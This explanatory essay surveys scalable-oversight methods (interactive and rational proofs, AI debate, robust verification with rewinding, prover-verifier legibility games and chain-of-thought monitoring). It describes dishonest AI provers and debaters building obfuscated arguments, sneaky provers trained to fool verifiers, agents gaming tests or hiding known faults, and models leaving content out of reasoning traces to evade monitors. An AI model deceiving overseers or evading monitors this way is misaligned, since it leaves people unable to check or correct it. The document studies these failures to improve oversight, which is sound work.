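Ordinary computers could check every line of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026, so it did not need any of this. The PCP theorem would matter more for a proof too long for even the verifier's computer to check.

### Proofs by ordinary machines

In 2008, Goldwasser and colleagues first presented a proof system in which an honest prover needs only limited computing power. They subtitled it "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter novels. The prover's work is polynomial in the size of the original computation. If the computation is shallow, the verifier does little more than read the input. Soundness holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

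A computation is shallow if it has no long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Adding a billion numbers takes nearly a billion additions, but enough processors adding them in pairs could finish in 30 rounds, so the depth is 30. The protocol arranges the computation in layers and starts with the prover's claim about the final output. Sum-check turns this into a claim about the layer below, then the next, until it reaches a claim about the input, which the verifier can check directly. If every step depends on the one before, there are as many layers as steps, and the verifier saves no work.

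The computation must also have a short, regular description, because otherwise the verifier would have to read all of it to know what to check. For irregular computations, Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier read the whole structure in advance and keep short notes, which it can use for only one proof.

They had in mind projects such as SETI@home, which sent radio recordings to volunteers' computers to search for signs of extraterrestrial life. A careless or malicious volunteer could report that a recording contained nothing, and the organisers could not repeat every search. A company that rents computing power has a similar problem, since the provider might lose some of the data or make an uncorrected error.

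These protocols took a long time to become practical. Thaler writes that naive implementations would have taken the prover trillions of years, even on very short computations. By 2023, systems descended from them were in commercial use, especially on blockchains, but proving a result still took a lot of computation. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) treats sum-check and the muggles protocol as essential to the field. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) considers a prover that is an AI model and gives the verifier a new ability to return the model to an earlier state and ask it a different question.

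### Paying the prover

A principal can avoid most of this machinery by paying the prover so that the truth is the most profitable answer. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) does this with a single message and a single test. In the bank example, the prover reports the fraction *q* of combinations that release a payment. The verifier picks one combination at random and records a result of 1 if it releases the payment and 0 if not. It then pays the prover 1 − (result − *q*)². The paper's own formula pays twice as much, which does not affect the incentives.

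| Reported fraction | Payment if result is 1 | Payment if result is 0 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/8 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 5/8 (true) | 0.859 | 0.609 | 0.766 |
| 6/8 | 0.938 | 0.438 | 0.750 |
| 8/8 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.625 |

The prover earns the most, on average, by reporting 5/8. Any other report reduces its average earnings by the square of the error, so reporting 6/8 reduces them by (1/8)², or about 0.016.

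The verifier never finds out whether the report was true. A result of 1 is possible after a report of either 6/8 or 5/8, and the verifier accepts both. It trusts the report because it assumes that the prover can work out the answer and wants only the payment. If the full payment were $1,000, reporting 6/8 would cost the prover about $16, so a prover who stood to gain $20 elsewhere from that false figure would report it.

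Because the error is squared, small miscounts carry almost no penalty. The party example has 20 variables and so 1,048,576 combinations, and a prover who miscounts by one loses about a trillionth of the reward offered. The host would have to offer more than a trillion dollars to make the difference between 300 lists and 301 worth a dollar.

A prover could therefore test 10,000 randomly chosen lists instead of all of them and report the fraction that met the conditions. This would take less than 1 percent of the effort and reduce its average earnings on a $1,000 payment by at most two and a half cents, but the host would get a good estimate instead of an exact count.

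The incentive is weakest for questions that depend on a single case. Determining whether any acceptable guest list exists may require distinguishing between none and one. The same is true of determining whether a program ever fails, if it fails on only one input in a million.

In an exchange with several rounds, the prover might accept a small loss now to earn more later. Azar and Micali prevent this by making each later reward too small to make up for the loss from an earlier lie. If the smallest lie costs the prover a trillionth of a round's reward, the next round's reward can be only about a trillionth as large.

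Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, study the utility gap, the amount a prover loses by misleading the verifier. They warn that if this loss is small, a prover may "get lazy" and return a default answer without calculating anything. They propose questioning several provers separately and basing the payment on how well their answers fit together. A wrong final answer can then cost the provers at least a fixed share of the payment, however large the problem is. This works even for some problems thought to be beyond any single prover, and two provers are enough. They may agree on a plan beforehand but must not communicate once the questions begin. Two copies of the same AI model could serve as the two provers if the principal kept them apart.

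A principal with only one prover can combine payment with an ordinary interactive proof. It pays a fixed fee if the answer passes sum-check and nothing if it fails, so a prover who is off by one list loses almost the whole fee. Azar and Micali use such a scheme to show that paid provers can establish everything in PSPACE. They also prove that, with polynomially many rounds, payment adds nothing to what a single prover can establish. The advantage of payment is speed, since one message and one test replace a long exchange, but small errors then cost the prover very little.

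### Confidence without understanding

An interactive proof can convince the verifier that a claim is true without explaining why. After sum-check, the host knows that exactly 300 guest lists are acceptable but has not seen any of them. Thaler describes the extreme case, zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal only that the claim is true. A customer could use one to prove to a bank that she knows her password without revealing any of it.

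This confidence is enough for a company that only needs to know its accounts add up, but not for an engineer who has to change a program.

The verifier also has to state the claim exactly. Freivalds' test confirms that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, but it would also pass if someone had filled *A* with last year's prices. If the host forgets to write down that two cousins are not on speaking terms, the prover can give a valid proof of the wrong number. In sum-check, the verifier must itself evaluate the polynomial at the end, so it must know the rule that the polynomial represents. If the prover supplies the polynomial, someone still has to check that it matches the bank's actual policy, which is easy with three approvers but much harder with two million lines of payments software. An interactive proof could confirm that the software, run on last year's invoices, would have paid out a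 certain total, but not that the bank owed that amount.

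## What changes when the answer depends on human judgement?

When an answer depends on human judgement, a principal has no general way to verify it without collecting a large share of the judgements directly. Researchers have found two ways round this. A second AI agent can search the first agent's work for mistakes, or the principal can rely only on conclusions that a few wrong judgements could not overturn.

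Suppose a company asks an AI agent to draft a contract with 10,000 clauses. The contract is acceptable only if every clause is, and only a lawyer can say whether a clause is acceptable. At five minutes a clause, she would need more than 800 hours to read them all, but skipping clauses is risky. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also uses contracts as an example, and cites a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million.

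### The lawyer as an oracle

Computer scientists model the lawyer as an oracle, because others can query her judgement but not inspect it. The company queries her judgement by paying her to read a clause, and the agent queries it by predicting what she would say. A theorem relativises if it still holds when both sides can query an oracle, whatever answers the oracle gives. Shamir's theorem about interactive proofs and the PCP theorem do not relativise, so neither guarantees anything about the contract.

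Human judgement causes a problem at the end of the sum-check protocol, when the verifier evaluates a polynomial at random numbers such as 7, 4 and 3. If the rule behind the polynomial includes the lawyer's opinions, so does the polynomial, and its value at a random point usually depends on her answer to every question anyone could ask her. Nobody can ask her for that value directly, because a computer stores a clause as a string of zeros and ones, and the digits 7, 4 and 3 don't represent any clause.

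*How to Avoid Debate* describes one exception, in which a single query is enough because the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial. This could apply to a database that someone trustworthy has already extended into a polynomial, but not to a lawyer's judgement.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove that no cleverer protocol would work for every oracle. To apply their argument to the contract, suppose the lawyer reads only 100 of the 10,000 clauses, chosen with whatever help the agent gives her, and always accepts a good contract. Now suppose one clause is bad. A dishonest agent can behave exactly as an honest agent would if that clause were good, so the lawyer notices a difference only if she reads it. If the bad clause is equally likely to be any of the 10,000, she reads it at most 1 percent of the time and therefore accepts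 the bad contract at least 99 percent of the time. Longer conversations do not help. Assuming that the agent has limited computing power does not help either, because the dishonest agent does no more work than the honest one.

The proof uses a random oracle, so knowing one answer does not help predict another. Lawyers are more predictable, since a lawyer who accepts a payment clause will probably accept another with the same wording. The theorem therefore does not rule out methods that assume something about the judgements, the agents or the conclusion.

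### Two agents and one disputed step

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI agents defend opposing answers and a person decides who wins. The agents narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for the person to judge.

Suppose the company wants to know how much the contract could cost it, and the lawyer could estimate the cost of each clause. Agent A says the total is $3 million, and agent B says this is too low. A must state the running total after the first 5,000 clauses. If B disputes that figure, they continue with the first half, and otherwise with the second. After at most 14 steps, they disagree about a single clause. The lawyer reads it, and her estimate decides the debate.

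*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process for software. One agent claims that a function returns the wrong value, the other defends the function by tracing what it does, and they eventually disagree about which version of a library the live system uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

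Debate avoids the impossibility theorem because B knows where the bad clause is and wants the lawyer to see it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class in Shamir's theorem, and that this result relativises.

Real AI systems have limited computing power, and in the original debate scheme an honest debater might have to simulate exponentially many steps to win. In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater needs only a little more computation than the task itself, even if its opponent has unlimited power. In one version, one debater writes out all its working, the other names a step it considers wrong, and a person judges that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the working is.

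Debaters must not be able to reinterpret their earlier statements. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, and found that dishonest debaters would make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot adapt its answer.

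People also disagree, so doubly-efficient debate lets agents state probabilities for human judgements. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an agent reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and must leave out studies with clearly flawed methods. It estimates that three quarters of people would see such a flaw in one study. If the other agent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first agent wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

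This saves effort only if small changes in people's answers have little effect on the final result. For the contract, the effect is large: if each clause independently has a 99.99 percent chance of satisfying a lawyer, all 10,000 pass 37 percent of the time, but at 99.98 percent, all pass only 14 percent of the time. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of this sensitivity, so it would exceed the number of clauses. Even when the result shifts no more than the individual answers do, the protocol's constants, as written, require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version would have to tolerate larger errors.

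Debate also makes strong assumptions about the agents. At least one must argue for the truth. Debate's designers expected this because they thought refuting a lie would usually be easier than telling one, but they acknowledged that it might not be. The two agents also need similar abilities. Doubly-efficient debate requires them to predict accurately what a person would say about any step, and it requires a complete written argument that people could check if they had enough time. After training, people no longer judge the debates, and users trust one agent's answer unless the other objects.

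### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano's most serious finding was that a dishonest debater can build an argument around a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simple illustration uses a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater picks a dividing point and claims that there is no prime factor below it and none above it. At least one claim must be false. But a debater who could always identify a false claim as the ranges narrowed would eventually find a factor, and that may take more computation than anyone has.

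Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest one. They worried more about the physics questions in their experiments, where they could always construct a dishonest argument that seemed indistinguishable from an honest one. To do this, a debater keeps adding supporting claims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. With enough claims, a debater with a wrong answer probably has several false ones to build on, and does not need to know which ones are false.

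An agent could do this with the contract by claiming that no combination of clauses makes the company liable for more than $1 million, and supporting this with 1,000 claims about different groups of clauses. A second agent might know from similar contracts that the conclusion is wrong, but not know which claim is false. If only one is false, checking a single claim at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

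The judge cannot always side with whoever alleges a hidden mistake, because a dishonest debater can make the same allegation about a long argument that is correct. If the judge checks a few steps, those steps will always be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for mistakes, or if many of its steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be false. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind.

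Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making A write out the whole argument. This gives up one of the main attractions of debate, the prospect of settling questions whose full arguments are too long to write.

### Betting on where the error is

In prover-estimator debate, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One agent, the prover, splits its answer into several claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a probability it considers too high or too low, and the next round is about that claim. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, by an amount that depends on the size of the error.

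Suppose this is the last round and the prover's conclusion needs all ten of its claims to be true. One is false, but neither agent knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent probability of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. The estimator has therefore kept the prover's average gain at zero without finding the false claim. An honest prover with ten true claims would gain 0.1 every time.

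But the protocol's main weakness is that this gain of 0.1 is small. A dishonest estimator can also give 90 percent to ten claims that are all true. Those figures are consistent with exactly one claim being false, so the estimator can reject a correct conclusion and lose only 0.1. With more rounds, it can make the loss even smaller.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each claim's correct answer is changed with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. For example, suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. That majority disappears only if at least 10 of the 40 are wrong. If each is wrong with probability *ε*, then 40*ε* are wrong on average, so the probability that 10 or more are wrong is at most 4*ε*, and *ρ* is 4. If the conclusion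 needed all 40 studies to be right, *ρ* would be 40.

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. Suppose the prover splits the 10,000 clauses into ten groups, then splits each group into ten, and so on, reaching single clauses after four rounds. Since every clause has to be acceptable, *ρ* is 10 and training needs on the order of 10,000 debates, one for every clause. If each conclusion needed only a majority of its ten claims, and all ten were true, *ρ* would be 2 and training would need about 16 debates.

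The protocol may reject a correct argument if it is not stable, but an honest estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from profiting on average. The company would lose a usable contract instead of signing a bad one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

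The protocol is still far from practical use. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of claims in a round. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion. The proof shows that good estimates exist by describing a procedure that would need the true answers, so training would have to find the estimates in some other way. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

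### One agent and a robust conclusion

Both kinds of debate rely on a second agent. *How to Avoid Debate* shows how to use only one agent if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

In the simplest version, the agent first records every question it would put to the lawyer and the answer she would give. It sends the company a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, which prevents the agent from altering the record later. The agent then proves that the conclusion follows from the recorded answers. This step does not involve the lawyer's judgement, so existing methods for checking long computations can handle it. Finally, the company picks some entries at random, asks the lawyer the same questions and rejects the conclusion if any of her answers differ from the record.

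If a false conclusion requires more than a fraction *ε* of the answers to be wrong, the probability that *k* random checks all miss the wrong answers is at most (1 − *ε*)^*k*. With *ε* at 1 percent, 300 checks find a wrong answer about 95 percent of the time, whether the record contains 10,000 answers or 10 million.

A conclusion is less robust when the case is close. Suppose the company has 10,000 contracts and asks whether most of them allow it to cancel without a penalty. A lawyer has to judge each one. The agent's goal is to answer yes, although the true answer is no.

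| Contracts that allow it | False answers the agent needs | Chance that 300 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,001 | over 99.9% |
| 4,900 | 101 | 95% |
| 4,990 | 11 | 28% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 3% |

The agent's record is useful even for this simple question. If 4,900 contracts allow cancellation, an ordinary sample of 300 would estimate the share only to within about 6 percentage points, too imprecise to show whether the share is above half. With the record, the lawyer only has to find one answer in it that disagrees with her own.

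However, the same strictness can also make honest agents fail, because the protocol assumes that the agent knows exactly what the lawyer would say. An honest agent that predicts her answers correctly 99 percent of the time would pass all 300 checks only 5 percent of the time, no more often than a dishonest agent with 1 percent of its answers wrong. The company could allow a few disagreements, but it would then need a more robust conclusion or more checks.

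The company also has to specify in advance which questions matter and how the answers combine. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open what to do when the principal could not have described the task at all, and which realistic tasks are robust enough for the method to work.

### Rewinding the agent

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* replaces the cryptographic fingerprint with the company's ability to rewind an AI agent, which it could not do with a human witness. The company can save the agent's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The agent does not remember the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit. This has the same effect as making the agent write down all its answers before the questioning begins.

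This needs less work than earlier methods for robust computations, and its guarantee holds even if the agent has unlimited computing power. But the guarantee fails unless the company rewinds everything the agent can use as memory, including any file or website where it could leave itself a note.

The paper tests the method on images of handwritten digits. The oracle is a small image classifier that predicts the digit from only six pixels of an image. It is right for 59.4 percent of randomly chosen sets of pixels. The prover claims that the classifier would predict a certain digit for most of a large collection of such sets. The largest collections contained 2^26 (about 67 million) sets. Across collections of different sizes, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, and the chance of accepting a false claim was less than one in a trillion.

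So few queries were enough because the conclusions were very robust. A typical conclusion would have stayed the same even if about 31 percent of the classifier's answers had changed. If it had tolerated changes to only 1 percent, reaching the same certainty would have taken about 2,800 queries. The experimenters selected 50 images that were already robust, so the result does not show how often ordinary tasks would be robust enough.

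They also point out that the verifier could have learned the majority without a prover, by trying about as many sets of pixels at random. A prover becomes necessary when the computation does more with the answers than count them, or when later questions depend on earlier answers. The experiment included neither, but it does show that the protocol runs. In the largest cases, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. The verifier saved time only above about seven million sets, but it would have saved time with far fewer sets if each query had been slow, as a question to a lawyer would be.

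### A contract that one clause can ruin

The 10,000-clause contract is not robust, because a single bad clause makes it unacceptable. A dishonest agent needs only one false answer, and 300 random checks have a 3 percent chance of finding it. Rewinding does not help, because the agent can repeat the same false answer every time and answer everything else truthfully.

*How to Avoid Debate* suggests that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, might make many tasks robust. This reduces the effect of occasional human mistakes. If three lawyers each misjudge a clause 5 percent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time. But redundancy does not make the contract robust against a dishonest agent. With three lawyers instead of one, the agent has to falsify two answers in 30,000 rather than one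 in 10,000. That is a smaller share, and 300 checks would find one of the two only about 2 percent of the time.

Rewriting the agent's record the way proofs are rewritten for the PCP theorem would not help either. That method relies on polynomials, as sum-check does, so it fails here for the same reason.

The company may do better by changing the contract. Suppose the contract limits the loss from any one clause to $1,000. To hide a total loss of more than $100,000, the agent would have to misreport more than 100 clauses, and 300 checks would find one of them about 95 percent of the time. The lawyer would have to read the limiting clause herself and make sure it overrides the rest of the contract. A limit on damages works for financial losses but not for every kind of harm. For example, it would not bring back the company's main patent if a clause gave it away.

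Otherwise, the company needs an agent that will point to the bad clause, as in debate, or a lawyer who reads everything.

### Judges who make the same mistake

The lawyer may also be wrong. If her mistakes are scattered, the company can allow for them by having her check more answers. In a record where 1 percent of answers are false, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one if she recognises every false answer she checks. If she recognised only 44 percent of them, like the experts who reviewed AI assessments of teaching videos, the chance would fall to 73 percent, and she would need about 680 checks to bring it back to 95 percent.

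More checks do not help if the lawyer always makes the same mistake. Suppose 300 of the clauses depend on foreign law, and she wrongly believes they are harmless. The agent correctly predicts her answers and records all 300 as acceptable. Every check confirms the record, because the protocol compares the agent's answers with hers. Similarly, if the image classifier usually mistook a 4 for a 9, the verifier would have confirmed the 9 with near certainty.

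Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If the three lawyers all misread the same clauses, their error rate would stay at 5 percent instead of falling to 0.7 percent. Debate has the same problem, because a second agent can point the lawyer to a bad clause and she may still approve it.

Training can make shared mistakes more harmful. In the work of Wen and colleagues, training led to programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to run, and a contract-drafting agent rewarded for lawyers' approval might similarly learn which bad clauses they overlook. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2023 whether debate could still work if the oracle answered some questions incorrectly, and the 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem. For the foreign-law clauses, one opinion from a lawyer qualified in that country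 would help more than any number of further checks by the first lawyer.

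## Can AI systems be trained to give evidence that people can check?

Developers can train an AI system to write solutions that people check more accurately, at least in school mathematics. The method imitates an interactive proof, but its verifier is a small trained model, so nothing guarantees that it will catch a false answer. The first large experiment made solutions easier to check but less often correct. A later design avoided this loss of correctness, but its designers did not test whether people could check the solutions.

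### Correct but unreadable

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate. The decline was worst on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

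The researchers wanted to preserve legibility, which is how well a given reader can tell correct from incorrect versions of an output by reading it. They adapted a game that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A small model, the verifier, scores solutions. A large model plays two provers, and its instructions tell it which one to be. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover tries to write incorrect ones that do equally well. Training goes in rounds:

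1. The researchers split problems with known answers into two halves, so that the verifier and the provers never train on the same problem.
2. They train the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions until it tends to score the correct ones higher.
3. They hold the verifier fixed and train the large model in both roles against its scores.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, return both models to their starting state and begin again.

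The verifier therefore learns from the tricks that fooled its predecessor. Suppose a prover writes four solutions to one problem. The rewards below use invented scores, measured relative to the average of the four.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Incorrect | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −2 | −1 | −1 |

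The helpful prover is rewarded for a correct solution only if the verifier finds it more convincing than average. The penalty is only 0.2 for an incorrect solution that scores 0.2 above average, but 1 for a correct solution that scores below average. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because training went badly when correctness came first. In that case, the two provers seemed to settle into different styles, and the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of finding the error.

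In an idealised version of the game, the verifier commits to a scoring rule and the provers then respond as well as they can. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this game is in equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover is always correct and believed (perfect completeness) and the verifier never accepts an incorrect solution (perfect soundness). The proof assumes that provers can write anything, and it does not show that training real models will reach the equilibrium.

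The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution is orderly, but it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore concludes that the flatmates need four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

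### What the human judges could tell

In the main test, 75 people had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they made 15,983 judgements in total. Judges became faster and more accurate with each round of the helpful prover's training. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the untrained model, and many more of them were correct.

However, the incorrect solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The evidence about deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's work fell from round to round, which suggests that errors which fool a small model also fool people. But the judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue alone could explain the fall. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the judges may have learned or grown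 tired.

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness.

Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a principal has 100 problems and cannot judge the more accurate model's solutions at all. Accepting all of them yields 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If the same principal judges the legible model's solutions correctly 90 percent of the time, the principal accepts 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones, leaving 42 problems unsolved. If an unsolved problem counts as zero, the legible model is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times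 as much harm as a right answer does good.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax because their model used the same text to work out the answer and to present it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its reasoning into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver for correctness and then did not train it further. A translator receives the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and argue for it convincingly. In its sneaky role, it is told the correct answer and must argue for a different one. A text that meets the requirements of its role always receives a higher reward than one that does not, and among texts that meet them, more convincing ones receive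 higher rewards. The verifier is trained to separate correct final answers from incorrect ones.

At equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every translation of a correct answer and rejects every text with an incorrect answer. The solver can still be wrong. If it were right 57 percent of the time, the verifier would accept those answers and reject the other 43 percent. But the theorem assumes a perfect verifier is available, and a small model may never become one.

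Kim and Lee tested the method with small open models on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as Kirchner and colleagues did | 22.3% |

The translator avoids this loss of accuracy largely because its instructions include the solver's answer and tell it to finish with that answer, which it did 99.8 percent of the time. The single prover's result probably overstates the loss. Kim and Lee changed several details of the original method, and they note that the prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may have caused some of the loss.

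There is much less evidence on checkability. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had probably become harder to fool. Kim and Lee observed that translations generally became shorter and better organised, but they ran no test with human readers.

One of their samples shows why shorter text may not be easier to check. The question is how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates that today's figure is 126 and then answers 168, without adding 42 and 126. The sneaky translator goes through the same two steps and answers 126. Every calculation in both texts is correct, and the wrong answer seems to follow more directly from the last step than the right one does. This can happen because the training objective tests only the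 final number.

### Questioning one prover or two

In both of these systems, the verifier reads one text and decides. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), the verifier also learns to ask questions. In theory, a single message can establish only claims that have a reasonably short written proof, while questioning one prover can establish any claim in PSPACE, as debate can. Questioning two provers who cannot communicate extends this to claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long.

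Hammond and Adam-Day also prove that an equilibrium of the single-message game is not necessarily a valid proof system, or vice versa. They make the two match by letting the provers and verifier exchange several messages and by scoring the verifier on its worst-case performance instead of its average.

In their first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points and links were identical apart from their labels. With one prover to question, it learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly. It can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the corresponding point in the other. The single-message protocol and the two-prover protocols brought no improvement on this task. A verifier that only receives a message cannot ask such questions, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

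The second experiment is closer to the bank's problem. GPT-4o acted as prover, and the smaller GPT-4o mini judged whether a Python program met its written specification. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained to work alone, and questioning one or two provers helped most, by about 11 percent. The verifier had ten attempts at each program, and questioning two provers left the fewest programs that it misjudged every time. That matters more than the average to a principal who fears a single disastrous error.

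These gains depend on how the models were trained. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected a flaw in the training method, the verifier became much more accurate working alone, but the protocols' average accuracy changed little. Debate then did particularly well on the hardest programs. The experiments therefore give no firm reason to prefer one prover or two. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods do not guarantee safety, and that training a prover to mislead a verifier could also produce models that manipulate people.

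### Is a small model a fair stand-in for a person?

Small models are useful substitutes for human judges during training because people are too slow and expensive to judge every solution. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised to find that solutions a small model could check more easily were also easier for people to check.

But this worked only when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the two were equal, the prover's writing was accurate but hard to follow, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Poorly chosen training settings may have contributed to both failures. There is no obvious way to place a human reader on this scale, and a developer can't adjust the reader's ability as they can the verifier's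 size.

In a further experiment, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which resembles ordinary training on human approval. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This gives some reason to doubt that what helps the verifier also helps people, but it does not refute the idea, because the result also comes from the flawed pilot.

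The judges' task was also easier than the one that most concerns a principal. Most adults could solve a school mathematics problem themselves in a few minutes, so the experiment shows that training a model can help people who are in a hurry, but not that it can help them judge something they could never have worked out. The method also needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether legibility carries over to other subjects. If the answers came from human judgement, the verifier would learn any mistakes that the judges shared.

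A principal that tests its reviewers by planting errors could use errors from the sneaky prover, which is trained to make ones that are hard to spot.

### A justification and a record of reasoning

Even a checkable solution may not describe how the model reached its answer. A justification gives reasons that a reader can check without knowing where they came from, while a record shows the steps that led to the answer. A pupil's neat solution is a justification, and the scrap paper with the crossed-out attempts is the record.

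A justification is enough to show that the answer to a mathematical question is right. If 42 and 126 add up to 168, that answer is right even if the solver guessed it. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish checking a solution from explaining the reasoning of the model that wrote it, and point out that either is possible without the other.

A principal needs a record of the agent's reasoning when the question is about the agent itself. Suppose the agent that rebuilt the bank's payments software noticed that employees could approve their own invoices, but said nothing because the bank's tests did not cover this. It could still clearly and accurately justify its claim that the software passes every test. Only that record might reveal that the agent knew about the fault.

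A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the nearest thing to such a record. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warn that this misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

People's ability to monitor AI systems seems to be shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A Chinese news account of the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports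 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly instructed the models in its tests, so the results do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links reasoning without written steps to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and predicts that monitoring will become harder as models improve.

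None of this weakens a justification that the principal can check in full. A valid proof is still valid if the model found it without writing anything down. But such justifications may be harder to produce without written steps like the ones Kim and Lee's translator had from the solver. If the solver supplies only an answer, the translator has to find an argument for it, which may be as hard as solving the problem.

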